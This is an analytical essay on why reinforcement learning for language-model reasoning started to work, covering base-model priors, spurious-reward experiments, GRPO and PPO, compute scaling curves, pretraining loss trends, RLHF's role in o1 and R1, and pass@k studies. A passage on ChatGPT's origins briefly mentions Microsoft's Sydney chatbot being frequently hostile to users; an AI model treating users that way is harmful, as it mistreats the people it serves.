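A language model gets its early successes from pretraining, and some arithmetic shows how much depends on them. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A base model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. An untrained network chooses its tokens almost at random. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the correct answer is a specific sequence of five, it succeeds about once in $10^{25}$ attempts. It would almost certainly never succeed in a training run of 5.3 million attempts, like R1-Zero's.

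The starting success rate also affects how long training takes after the first success. Consider a toy model with one parameter $\theta$, which succeeds with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and earns 1 for each success. The gradient of its expected reward is $p(1-p)$. If training moves $\theta$ in proportion to this gradient, $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \;=\; p^2(1-p)^2$$

When $p$ starts small, the time needed to reach 50 per cent is roughly one divided by the starting value. The time is about 25 units from a start of 5 per cent, 108 from 1 per cent and 1,013 from 0.1 per cent. A base model that improves from one success in a thousand to one in twenty still fails 95 per cent of the time, but it needs only about one-fortieth as much training to reach 50 per cent. Steady progress in pretraining could therefore make reinforcement learning suddenly look practical after years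 of looking hopeless.

An average success rate doesn't show whether a model can learn from its attempts, though. A model that averages 5 per cent might solve each problem in one attempt out of twenty, or it might always solve one problem in twenty and never solve the rest. In the second case it has nothing to learn from, however many attempts it makes. This may partly explain why STaR helped GPT-J so little on GSM8K.

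There are four common explanations for the success of reinforcement learning: better base models, better rewards, better algorithms and engineering, and more computing power. Any of them may have been necessary, but only a factor that changed shortly before 2024 could explain the timing.

### What pretraining supplied

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued for the importance of base models in the essay "The Second Half" (2025). In *Why Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Baobao Algorithm Notes summarises his claim as "reinforcement learning finally generalises because of large-scale language pretraining and reasoning". Yao divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the agent's prior knowledge. Researchers concentrated on algorithms for decades, and OpenAI then put great effort into environments, including Universe. Few people worked on prior knowledge,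 which in Yao's view turned out to matter most and came from outside reinforcement learning.

Yao's argument also covers reasoning. A chain of thought gives an agent an enormous number of extra actions, none of which changes the world or earns a reward by itself. These would only make it harder for an untrained agent to find the actions that do earn rewards. A model trained on a great deal of human reasoning is more likely to produce useful thoughts, even in situations that were not in its training data.

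Earlier evidence for the general point came from games. Quanta Magazine's *Machines Learn Better if We Teach Them the Basics* describes agents that first learned from recordings, such as ordinary players' games of NetHack, and then trained by reinforcement learning. They did better than conventionally trained agents in all five environments the researchers tried, and the recorded play did not have to be particularly good.

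For language models, the cleanest comparison is in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to two base models with 3 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2. They trained both on Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. Qwen reached about 60 per cent accuracy and Llama about 30 per cent.

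Before reinforcement learning, Qwen sometimes checked its results, abandoned a failing approach, set intermediate goals or worked backwards from the target. Llama rarely did. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama on a small set of examples containing these behaviors, reinforcement learning improved it about as much as Qwen. Examples with the same behaviors but wrong final answers worked equally well. Further pretraining on mathematical text selected for these behaviors also closed the gap. The experiment covers only small models and one game, but it shows that two base models of the same size can differ greatly in how much they gain from reinforcement learning, and that their pretraining data is at least part of the reason.

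Xiaomi's report on MiMo (2025) describes how the company prepared a base model for reinforcement learning. It pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model on 25 trillion tokens, after filtering and mixing the text to include more reasoning. Reinforcement learning on 130,000 mathematics and programming problems then raised the base model's score on the 2024 AIME from 32.9 to 56.4 per cent. A version that was fine-tuned on demonstrations before reinforcement learning reached 68.2 per cent. Xiaomi concluded that the result depends on the reasoning potential of the base model. However, the last part of pretraining included synthetic solutions to problems, so the base model had already seen something close to demonstrations.

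Developers often call such a stage mid-training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL* that language models need it to benefit fully from reinforcement learning. In their theory, good mid-training narrows the choices to a small set of useful actions, so reinforcement learning can select among them quickly.

*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) disputes that next-token training is the right source of prior knowledge. It reports that models that could easily sort or print in Python and Java struggled with the same tasks in obscure programming languages. OpenAI's o1 also struggled but did best, which suggests that reinforcement learning had helped. The tests are from early 2025 and cannot show that pretraining with rewards would have done better.

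### Improvement without a useful reward

The importance of the base model raises the question of how much the reward contributes. "Spurious Rewards" (Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, with several rewards, some of them uninformative or misleading. The researchers measured the gain from each on a 500-problem test from the MATH collection.

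| What earned the reward | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, regardless of the answer | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Training with a random reward produced nearly three quarters of the gain from a correct one. Choshen and colleagues had seen a similar but much smaller effect in translation, using a constant reward.

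Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to the model's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning. Before training, it did this in about 65 per cent of its answers, and those answers were more often right, even though nothing ran the code. After training, the share rose above 90 per cent, even with random rewards. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked a comparably useful tendency, gained little from the uninformative rewards and sometimes got worse.

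Random rewards should cancel out on average, so the researchers attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping, which limits changes in a token's probability to about 20 per cent. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20 per cent without passing 1, so clipping limits only its falls, which leaves a small net push upwards. For a token with a probability of 0.02, clipping limits both rises and falls. Over many updates, this difference favours whatever the model already tends to do. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, the consistent benefit of random rewards disappeared.

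Some of the gain in the table may also come from recalling answers more reliably. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 models could complete many of the test problems when given only the first part, which suggests that the problems were in their training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards helped and random ones did not.

The Qwen result shows that a higher score after training is not enough evidence that a model learned from its reward which answers were right. Researchers also need to test a random reward and more than one family of models. Many papers in early 2025 used only Qwen models and did not test a random reward.

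Rewards still matter, because correct rewards helped a wider range of models than uninformative ones did. The uninformative rewards worked for models that had a good habit to reinforce, but a random reward cannot correct a model's bad habits. Nobody has shown that random rewards can produce an improvement comparable to R1-Zero's on the AIME.

### The reward came first

Tasks with checkable answers existed well before reasoning models. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues trained a model on whether its final answers were correct, and it did only about as well as a model trained by imitation. A reliable check therefore cannot have been enough to make reinforcement learning work.

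Reliable rewards probably helped mainly by letting training continue for thousands of updates, whereas training on preference rewards had to stop after a few hundred. This helps explain how far reinforcement learning could go once base models were good enough for it to start.

Reinforcement learning also requires a supply of problems, and that supply changed after 2024. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* explains that teaching a model to operate a computer can involve building copies of existing websites for it to practise on. This is slow, mostly routine software engineering, so AI companies outsource much of it.

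### Simpler algorithms and careful engineering

If a better algorithm had made the difference, one would expect it to be more sophisticated than the old ones. The trend was mostly in the other direction. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian and colleagues went back to REINFORCE for training on human preferences. They treated the whole answer as one action and used the other answers to the same prompt as the baseline:

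$$A_i \;=\; r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j \;=\; \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

The second form is close to GRPO, which also divides the same difference from the average by the standard deviation. These simple methods did better than both PPO and DPO in summarising and dialogue.

Their explanation is the strength of the base model. PPO's clipping and value network protect a policy from large, noisy updates, which are a serious danger when the policy starts from random behaviour. A pretrained and fine-tuned language model already gives most of its probability to a few sensible tokens, so its updates are much less noisy. The older algorithms had therefore always been adequate for language models that were good enough.

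*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar view of DeepSeek's results. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero started, already produced some self-correcting remarks like those DeepSeek had described as emerging during training. Liu and colleagues also found that GRPO penalises each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is longer, which encourages the model to write long wrong answers. Some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers may therefore have come from the formula rather than from deeper reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained without GRPO's divisions by answer length and by the standard deviation of the rewards reached 43.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, and its wrong answers stayed shorter.

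Small engineering details can matter more than the choice of formula. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used separate programs to generate answers and to train on them, as most developers do. The two programs computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, which distorted the ratio $\rho$ that GRPO-like methods rely on. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated limit of the model's pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. Whether they divided the advantage by the standard deviation of the group, by that of the whole batch or by nothing made hardly any difference.

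A beginner could easily miss a fault like that and conclude that the method doesn't work, as Irpan's readers might have done in 2018. Engineering was necessary for good results, but it does not explain why simple algorithms were suddenly enough.

### What more computing buys

The same study is the most systematic evidence on computing. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems under different settings. They kept 1,000 problems aside and measured how often the model solved them as training went on. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

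$$R_C - R_0 \;=\; (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, $R_C$ is the pass rate after an amount of computing $C$, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computing that produces half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. If $B$ is 1, ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ produces 91 per cent of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points.

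The researchers tested the formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. Reinforcement learning had been notorious for results that depended on the random seed, so predicting how a run would go was an achievement in itself.

Most of the settings tested changed how quickly training approached the performance ceiling but hardly moved the ceiling. This was true of the order of the problems, the way the loss was averaged, and letting the generating programs keep working while the model updated, though that last change saved a lot of idle time. The loss function was an exception, as two newer ones, GSPO and CISPO, had much higher ceilings than DAPO. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so small experiments can lead researchers to choose the wrong method.

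A larger model also had a higher ceiling. The formula applies to one model and one set of problems, and with both fixed, more reinforcement learning eventually stops improving results. A developer then needs a better training recipe, new problems or a better base model to improve them further.

The first successes used little computing for reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. R1-Zero used about 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. InstructGPT's share was smaller still. Reinforcement-learning compute then grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. More computing therefore explains much of the rapid progress after 2024, but not why the method began to work.

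Such growth can't last, because a developer who starts at 3.75 per cent of pretraining computing can increase the amount only about 27 times before the two are equal. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget, unless it takes computing from something else. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) used this reasoning to forecast a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks that models can complete by how long they would take a person. That length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

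### Pretraining speeds up again

Meanwhile, pretraining improved sharply. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the log-perplexity of the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability a model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better. OpenAI measures it on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce major mathematical results about 0.76. In natural logarithms, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent.

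Jakub Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's capabilities, while prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning bring them out. GPT-4 could already make good use of a chain of thought, which led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. In an earlier interview, covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models*, Pachocki described the relationship as less one-sided and questioned whether pretraining and reinforcement learning should count as separate stages at all.

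In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's figures as confirmation that pretraining still has room to improve, though many people had thought it did not.

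The cause of the acceleration is less certain. OpenAI credits mostly long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent AI systems that help with the research. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated improvements at once. If so, part of the acceleration is catching up after an unusually slow period. The two accounts are compatible, and neither implies that the recent pace will continue.

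The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better on perplexity than GPT-4, which is nearly three years older. If the figures are right, OpenAI's progress between the two models must have come almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI divided text into tokens after GPT-4, which would affect this comparison.

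Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the figures but stressed that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. He compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 gives the values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

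| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The index rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in the loss. GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, measured on different text from that used for OpenAI's models, while their index rose from 130 to 140.5.

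Reinforcement learning does not account for all of those 22 points. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models on most of the measures it examined. But heavier reinforcement learning, more computing at answer time and long chains of thought all arrived within a few months of each other, and Epoch AI could not separate their effects.

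The same drop in loss also does not always add the same amount of capability. Going from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 lowered the loss by 0.028 and added 10 points. At that rate, the drop of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have added about 50 points even without better reinforcement learning, but the actual gain was 27. According to 机器之心, METR also noted that the rise in the capability index had sped up much less than the fall in loss.

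On this evidence, reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning it made possible were the main source of OpenAI's gains from 2024 until late 2025. In 2026 they are one of two main sources, because pretraining is improving quickly again. Nobody has published an experiment that measures each source's contribution more exactly, for example by applying the newest reinforcement learning to an old base model. Developers can also partly substitute one for the other. Kaplan warns that if the industry agreed to limit only pretraining loss, companies would use smaller base models and train them much more heavily with reinforcement learning.

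## Do reasoning models descend from human-feedback training?

OpenAI released its first reasoning model less than two years after ChatGPT, and it made both by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained language model. The timing and the shared method suggest that reasoning models descend from human-feedback training, but the two could also be similar because both borrowed from the same older work.

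For each thing that human-feedback training and reasoning-model training share, we can ask what would have happened without human feedback. If reasoning models would have arrived much later or been much worse, human feedback was a cause. If developers used something built for human feedback but could easily have replaced it, it was a convenience. If both methods took it from somewhere else, they only resemble each other in that respect.

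### The algorithm and the penalty

Josh McGrath, who works on post-training at OpenAI, says in Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* (2025) that RLHF and RLVR are both policy-gradient methods and differ only in their input data. He finds it odd to call human feedback "nonverifiable", since a reward model that predicts people's preferences checks whether people will like the answer. He would rather rank rewards by how far a developer can trust them under heavy optimisation. The solution to a polynomial would rank high and a user's preference lower.

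Human-feedback training and the training of reasoning models use similar algorithms mostly because both inherited policy gradients from older reinforcement learning research. REINFORCE dates from 1992, and Schulman's team tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, two years before OpenAI's first results with human preferences on a language model. GRPO is a closer link between the two, although DeepSeek removed the reward model along the way. It first used GRPO with a learned reward model, and within a year it was using almost the same formula with checked answers.

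The KL penalty is better evidence of inheritance. It was meant to keep the policy close to text that the reward model could judge, which matters much less when a program checks answers against a key. DeepSeek's formula included it anyway, which suggests that its developers were adapting a recipe they already had. However, DAPO and AgentMath dropped the penalty and still produced good reasoning models, so it was a convenience rather than a necessity.

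### Tools and teams

Software made a bigger difference, at least outside the largest companies. In Interconnects' *An unexpected RL Renaissance*, a talk given soon after R1's release, Lambert compares the rush to build reasoning models with the rush that followed ChatGPT. In 2023, open-source developers wanted to reproduce human-feedback training but lacked the tools and data, so most, including the makers of Alpaca and Vicuña, settled for fine-tuning on demonstrations. By 2025 they had stable open-source libraries for human feedback, such as TRL and OpenRLHF, and were already using them to train reasoning models.

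So human feedback probably helped reasoning models spread quickly. It can't have been the only cause, because DeepSeek had also published its method. Kowalski's *GPT-5 ≈ o3.1! OpenAI Details Thinking Mechanism* reports that Jerry Tworek, who led the work on o1, credits the release of GRPO with helping American labs that had no advanced reinforcement learning programme to train reasoning models sooner.

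None of this explains o1, which came first. OpenAI had built its own systems for large-scale reinforcement learning during the Dota project, before it had a language-model product. But its human-feedback work was also important. Schulman told Patel in May 2024 that training models to follow instructions had been the company's flagship reinforcement learning effort in 2022, because those were the models it was selling. The reasoning team probably learned something from the company's several years of running reinforcement learning on language models, but how much is not public.

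### Step labels and the last stage of R1

The most direct connection between the two lines of work is Hunter Lightman, who led the 2023 project on step labels for mathematics and later worked on o1. His co-authors on the 2023 project included Schulman and Jan Leike, who had taken over Christiano's human-feedback team in 2021. The labels were also human feedback, but they recorded whether a step was correct rather than which answer someone preferred.

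Lightman's own account suggests that o1 owed little technically to earlier work. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he says that his group had built several specialised systems for mathematics, and that an early model trained with the o1 method scored higher than all of them. He had long waited to see a language model notice a mistake and go back, and had come to doubt that a model that only predicts the next token ever would, but this one did. Lightman does not say whether step labels contributed to the model's reward, so their role in o1 remains an open question, although some of the same people clearly worked on both. DeepSeek tried step-level reward models and gave them up, so they were not a cause of R1.

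DeepSeek used preference rewards to train R1, but added them only near the end of the final stage, too late to have produced the model's reasoning. Other training had already made R1 good at mathematics. The final stage, with the help of human feedback, improved R1 much more as an assistant than at mathematics.

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, makes the same distinction in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He says that pretraining and reasoning make a model more intelligent, and that adding computing power reliably increases the gain. He says post-training, by which he means work such as human feedback, shapes the model's personality and requires people to think hard about how an assistant should behave.

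### Reasoning without ratings

R1-Zero is the strongest evidence against the view that reasoning models descend from human-feedback training. It was trained without human ratings or a learned reward model, yet it nearly matched the finished R1 on the 2024 AIME. This suggests that human feedback isn't necessary for reasoning.

R1-Zero shows only that developers could do without human ratings in 2025, when they already knew from o1 that the goal was reachable. But two earlier methods also didn't need a reward model trained on preferences. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier from an answer key in 2021, before InstructGPT, and STaR started from a plain base model in 2022.

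Research on checked answers had therefore already begun separately when human feedback became a commercial success. But the two lines of research shared some people, since Schulman and Tworek were among Cobbe's co-authors.

### What the builders of o1 drew on

Interviews with five of o1's developers give a rough picture of where they came from.

| Researcher | Arrival at OpenAI | Work before o1 |
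|---|---|---|
| Ilge Akkaya | About 2019 | Robotics at OpenAI |
| Jerry Tworek | 2019 | Financial trading, then OpenAI's robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube |
| Hunter Lightman | About 2022 | Teaching language models mathematics |
| Ashvin Nair | September 2022, after an internship in 2017 | Robotics at Berkeley, then code generation at OpenAI |
| Noam Brown | After ChatGPT's release | Programs that play poker and other games |

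Brown told Sequoia Capital that he arrived believing that ChatGPT did not really think before it answered. Game-playing programs had improved enormously when they had more time. AlphaGo took about 30 seconds over a move, and was noticeably worse than the best humans if it had to move instantly. But it used that time for a kind of tree search that does not work in poker, so Brown wanted a more general way to think for longer. The team discussed how to make a model backtrack and correct itself. When they let it think for longer, at first as a baseline, it began to do both.

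Tworek was working in finance when DeepMind's DQN, which learned Atari games from the screen, convinced him that reinforcement learning could produce complex behaviour. By Kowalski's account, Tworek says that OpenAI has combined pretraining with reinforcement learning since 2019, and that its researchers had long used programming puzzles to test their ideas. He also credits human feedback with fixing GPT-4's early tendency to lose coherence in long answers. Kowalski adds that this fix led to the "ChatGPT moment", which cannot be quite right, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT on GPT-3.5.

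Nair, the most dismissive, calls human feedback something of a side branch in Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), because developers can't usefully put much computing power into it. He traces o1 to a conviction, held above all by Ilya Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, that reinforcement learning would eventually take models beyond copying the internet. He sees the Dota project as an earlier case of the same approach. He says that in 2023, reinforcement learning made a fairly small model reason unusually accurately and reach mathematics scores that would otherwise have needed much more pretraining. OpenAI then kept adding resources.

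McGrew puts the beginning earlier. He remembers experiments with extra computing at answer time in 2020, just after GPT-3, and says that OpenAI really began to develop reasoning in 2021. If he is right, the work started before InstructGPT was finished and well before ChatGPT. All of these people were speaking after o1 had succeeded, so they may remember being more certain than they were. Lightman and Akkaya admit that they were not sure at the time, and Akkaya had expected robotics to lead to general intelligence.

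Games and robotics, the other proposed ancestors, don't pass the test much better than human feedback does. Brown got an idea from games, but nothing in the interviews shows that o1 adopted AlphaGo's search, and DeepSeek's attempt at such a search failed. Lambert goes further in the Interconnects talk and treats self-play and computing at answer time as inspirations for the new training, or side effects of it. Robotics contributed researchers more than methods. Nair says that the techniques that excited researchers during his doctorate, such as value functions and learning from another policy's data, have mostly not worked out, and that the field had tuned them to its benchmarks. He thinks robotics did teach persistence and the habit of looking closely at data.

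### Would ChatGPT have happened without human feedback?

Human feedback could also have led to reasoning models indirectly. ChatGPT brought money and attention to the whole field, so if human feedback made ChatGPT possible, it may have helped pay for o1. In 2023 Christiano debated this with a critic, in response to people in AI safety who thought his research had sped up dangerous technology.

He argued in his defence that human feedback did not yet matter much commercially, because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder techniques could fix the most obvious faults. He added that the more valuable the method became, the more certain it was that somebody else would develop it. He said the point of starting early was to move on sooner to harder safety problems.

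The critic found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success, and thought human feedback was more or less the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. In the years since GPT-3, no other lab focused on capabilities had built a system for human-feedback training except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, so the invention did not look inevitable to the critic.

Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3. He added that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users and made it easy for anyone to try, and that the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. As evidence, he compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, trained by supervised fine-tuning, with its text-davinci-003, which was trained by reinforcement learning from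 human feedback and was only modestly better.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because, as another participant pointed out, OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on model outputs that human reviewers had rated highly. Both models had therefore learned from human ratings, so the difference between them shows what reinforcement learning added, not how much the ratings themselves contributed. The two models may also have differed in their pretraining data.

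The critic also argued that ratings were a more practical way to control a chatbot's behavior. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers, and writing example dialogues good enough to prevent this would, in the critic's view, have been much harder than collecting ratings. Christiano thought demonstrations gave finer control, and blamed the earlier failures on weak base models. Someone else suggested a compromise, that the two methods differ less in the quality of their good answers than in how often they produce terrible ones. That frequency matters a lot to a company deciding whether to release a product.

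Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, but the critic took its frequent hostility to users as an example of what happens without human-feedback training. One commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself in a way that other models without such training did not, which suggested poor data.

They also disagreed about who else would have done the work. Christiano said Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3, would "pretty obviously" have done this or something equally good. The critic did not accept Schulman as an independent example, because he shared Christiano's concern for safety and might have held back if someone had argued that the method would speed up commercial AI. A team with no connection to Christiano would have been better evidence.

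Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the practical effects than they first appeared to. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI and credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano called the $10 billion figure unreasonable until he learned that the critic was counting total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion. He then agreed that an increase of 2 to 5 per cent was plausible. He guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed human-level AI by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed eight to sixteen.

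Schulman's later account supports part of each position. He told Patel that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 without reinforcement learning could have got fairly close to ChatGPT, but not in one round with purely human-written examples. It would have taken several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs, which he said looks a bit more like reinforcement learning. So Christiano was probably right that ChatGPT did not depend on PPO, though the critic was probably also right that a stock of good dialogues would not have been enough. Human feedback alone does not explain ChatGPT's reception either, since OpenAI had released text-davinci-003, also trained with human feedback, a few days earlier without causing comparable excitement.

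In a more recent interview quoted by TeamDay, Schulman says that with full hindsight a few people could have built something at the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. His example is nanoGPT, a program for training language models that was written by one person and runs on a single machine. The example doesn't quite support the claim, because pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A server with eight of the best chips of 2018 could do at most about one petaflop/s, so it would have needed about ten years. With hindsight, the team could have used a smaller model and better data, but it would still have needed a lot of machines.

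If Schulman is even roughly right, a lack of ideas held the field back more than a lack of equipment did. That supports the critic's view more than Christiano's. Something that was possible in 2018 but did not appear until 2022 was not bound to arrive on a fixed schedule, so people who pursued the right idea early may have significantly changed when it appeared.

### What would settle the matter

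OpenAI's internal records would resolve several of these questions. They could show what reward the 2023 prototype used, whether its code came from the human-feedback project or from older work on games, and whether anyone used Lightman's step-level reward models. They could also show whether o1's reinforcement learning started from a base model or from one already tuned on human ratings. Budgets from before and after ChatGPT's release would show how much the product's success helped fund the reasoning team.

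Training runs could answer the technical part. Training R1-Zero came close to the right experiment, but its base model learned from web text that DeepSeek collected after ChatGPT's release. That text very probably included answers written by models trained with human feedback, so R1-Zero may have learned to imitate them in some ways. A cleaner test would be to pretrain a model only on text from before November 2022, make two copies, and train just one of them on human ratings. Both would then get the same reinforcement learning on checked answers, repeated with several random seeds. If the two ended up equally good at mathematics and code, reasoning models would not descend technically from human-feedback training in any important sense, although human feedback could still have sped up their development by making ChatGPT a success.

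## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME about fivefold. The model may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may have become reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers cannot tell which from a score based on one attempt at each problem, so they compare models over many attempts.

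### What repeated attempts measure

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has a more than 99 per cent chance ($1-0.98^{256}$) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 80 per cent, pass@1 rises by 78 points but pass@256 barely changes. A gain at $k=1$ may therefore be a gain in reliability rather than a new ability, so tests for new abilities need a large $k$.

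Drawing exactly $k$ answers and checking whether one is right gives a noisy estimate. The standard method generates $n$ answers to each problem, with $n \ge k$, counts the $c$ correct ones, and averages over problems

$$\text{pass@}k \;=\; 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. If 2 of 10 answers are correct and $k=5$, 56 of the 252 possible sets contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is $1-56/252$, or 78 per cent. Using the observed success rate of 20 per cent as $p$ in the simpler formula $1-(1-p)^k$ would give 67 per cent, but that formula gives estimates that are too low on average.

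A "new ability" could be a solution that was absent from the base model, so that no realistic number of attempts would produce it, one that the base model produced too rarely to be useful, or one that the trained model composed from skills the base model had separately. Sampling cannot prove that a solution is absent, since 1,024 failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of about 0.3 per cent.

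### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that reinforcement learning makes existing abilities more reliable. They compared open models before and after training on checked answers. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama for mathematics, and other models for programming and questions about images. They sampled up to 1,024 answers to each problem on the AIME and 128 on most of the other mathematics tests.

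The trained models were better at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k=128$. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

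The team also tracked one model, Qwen2.5-7B, during GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

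On new problems, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 updates, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. Across the six algorithms compared, pass@256 on these problems ended between 67.0 and 69.7, against 69.1 for the base model. The finding that training did not expand what the model could solve therefore looks firm in these experiments, but whether it shrank what the model could solve depends on how long training lasted.

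Yue and colleagues went further and concluded that all the trained models' reasoning already existed in the base models. Their evidence for this is more limited because it comes from only two AIME problems. On those problems, the base model gave the trained model's solutions about as high a probability as the likelier of its own. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after finding that training changed a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

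### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who made 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 per cent chance of getting the right answer at least once, and a base model's guesses are presumably better than random. Its lead at large $k$ might therefore come partly from bad reasoning that happened to reach the correct answer.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 5 of 6 problems (leaving out an ambiguous case), and the trained model to 4 of 6. The curves also crossed in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes all the tests by luck. So guessing cannot explain the whole pattern.

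Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the objection on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO, and counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought were correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge each chain several times, and checked some of its verdicts on difficult problems by hand.

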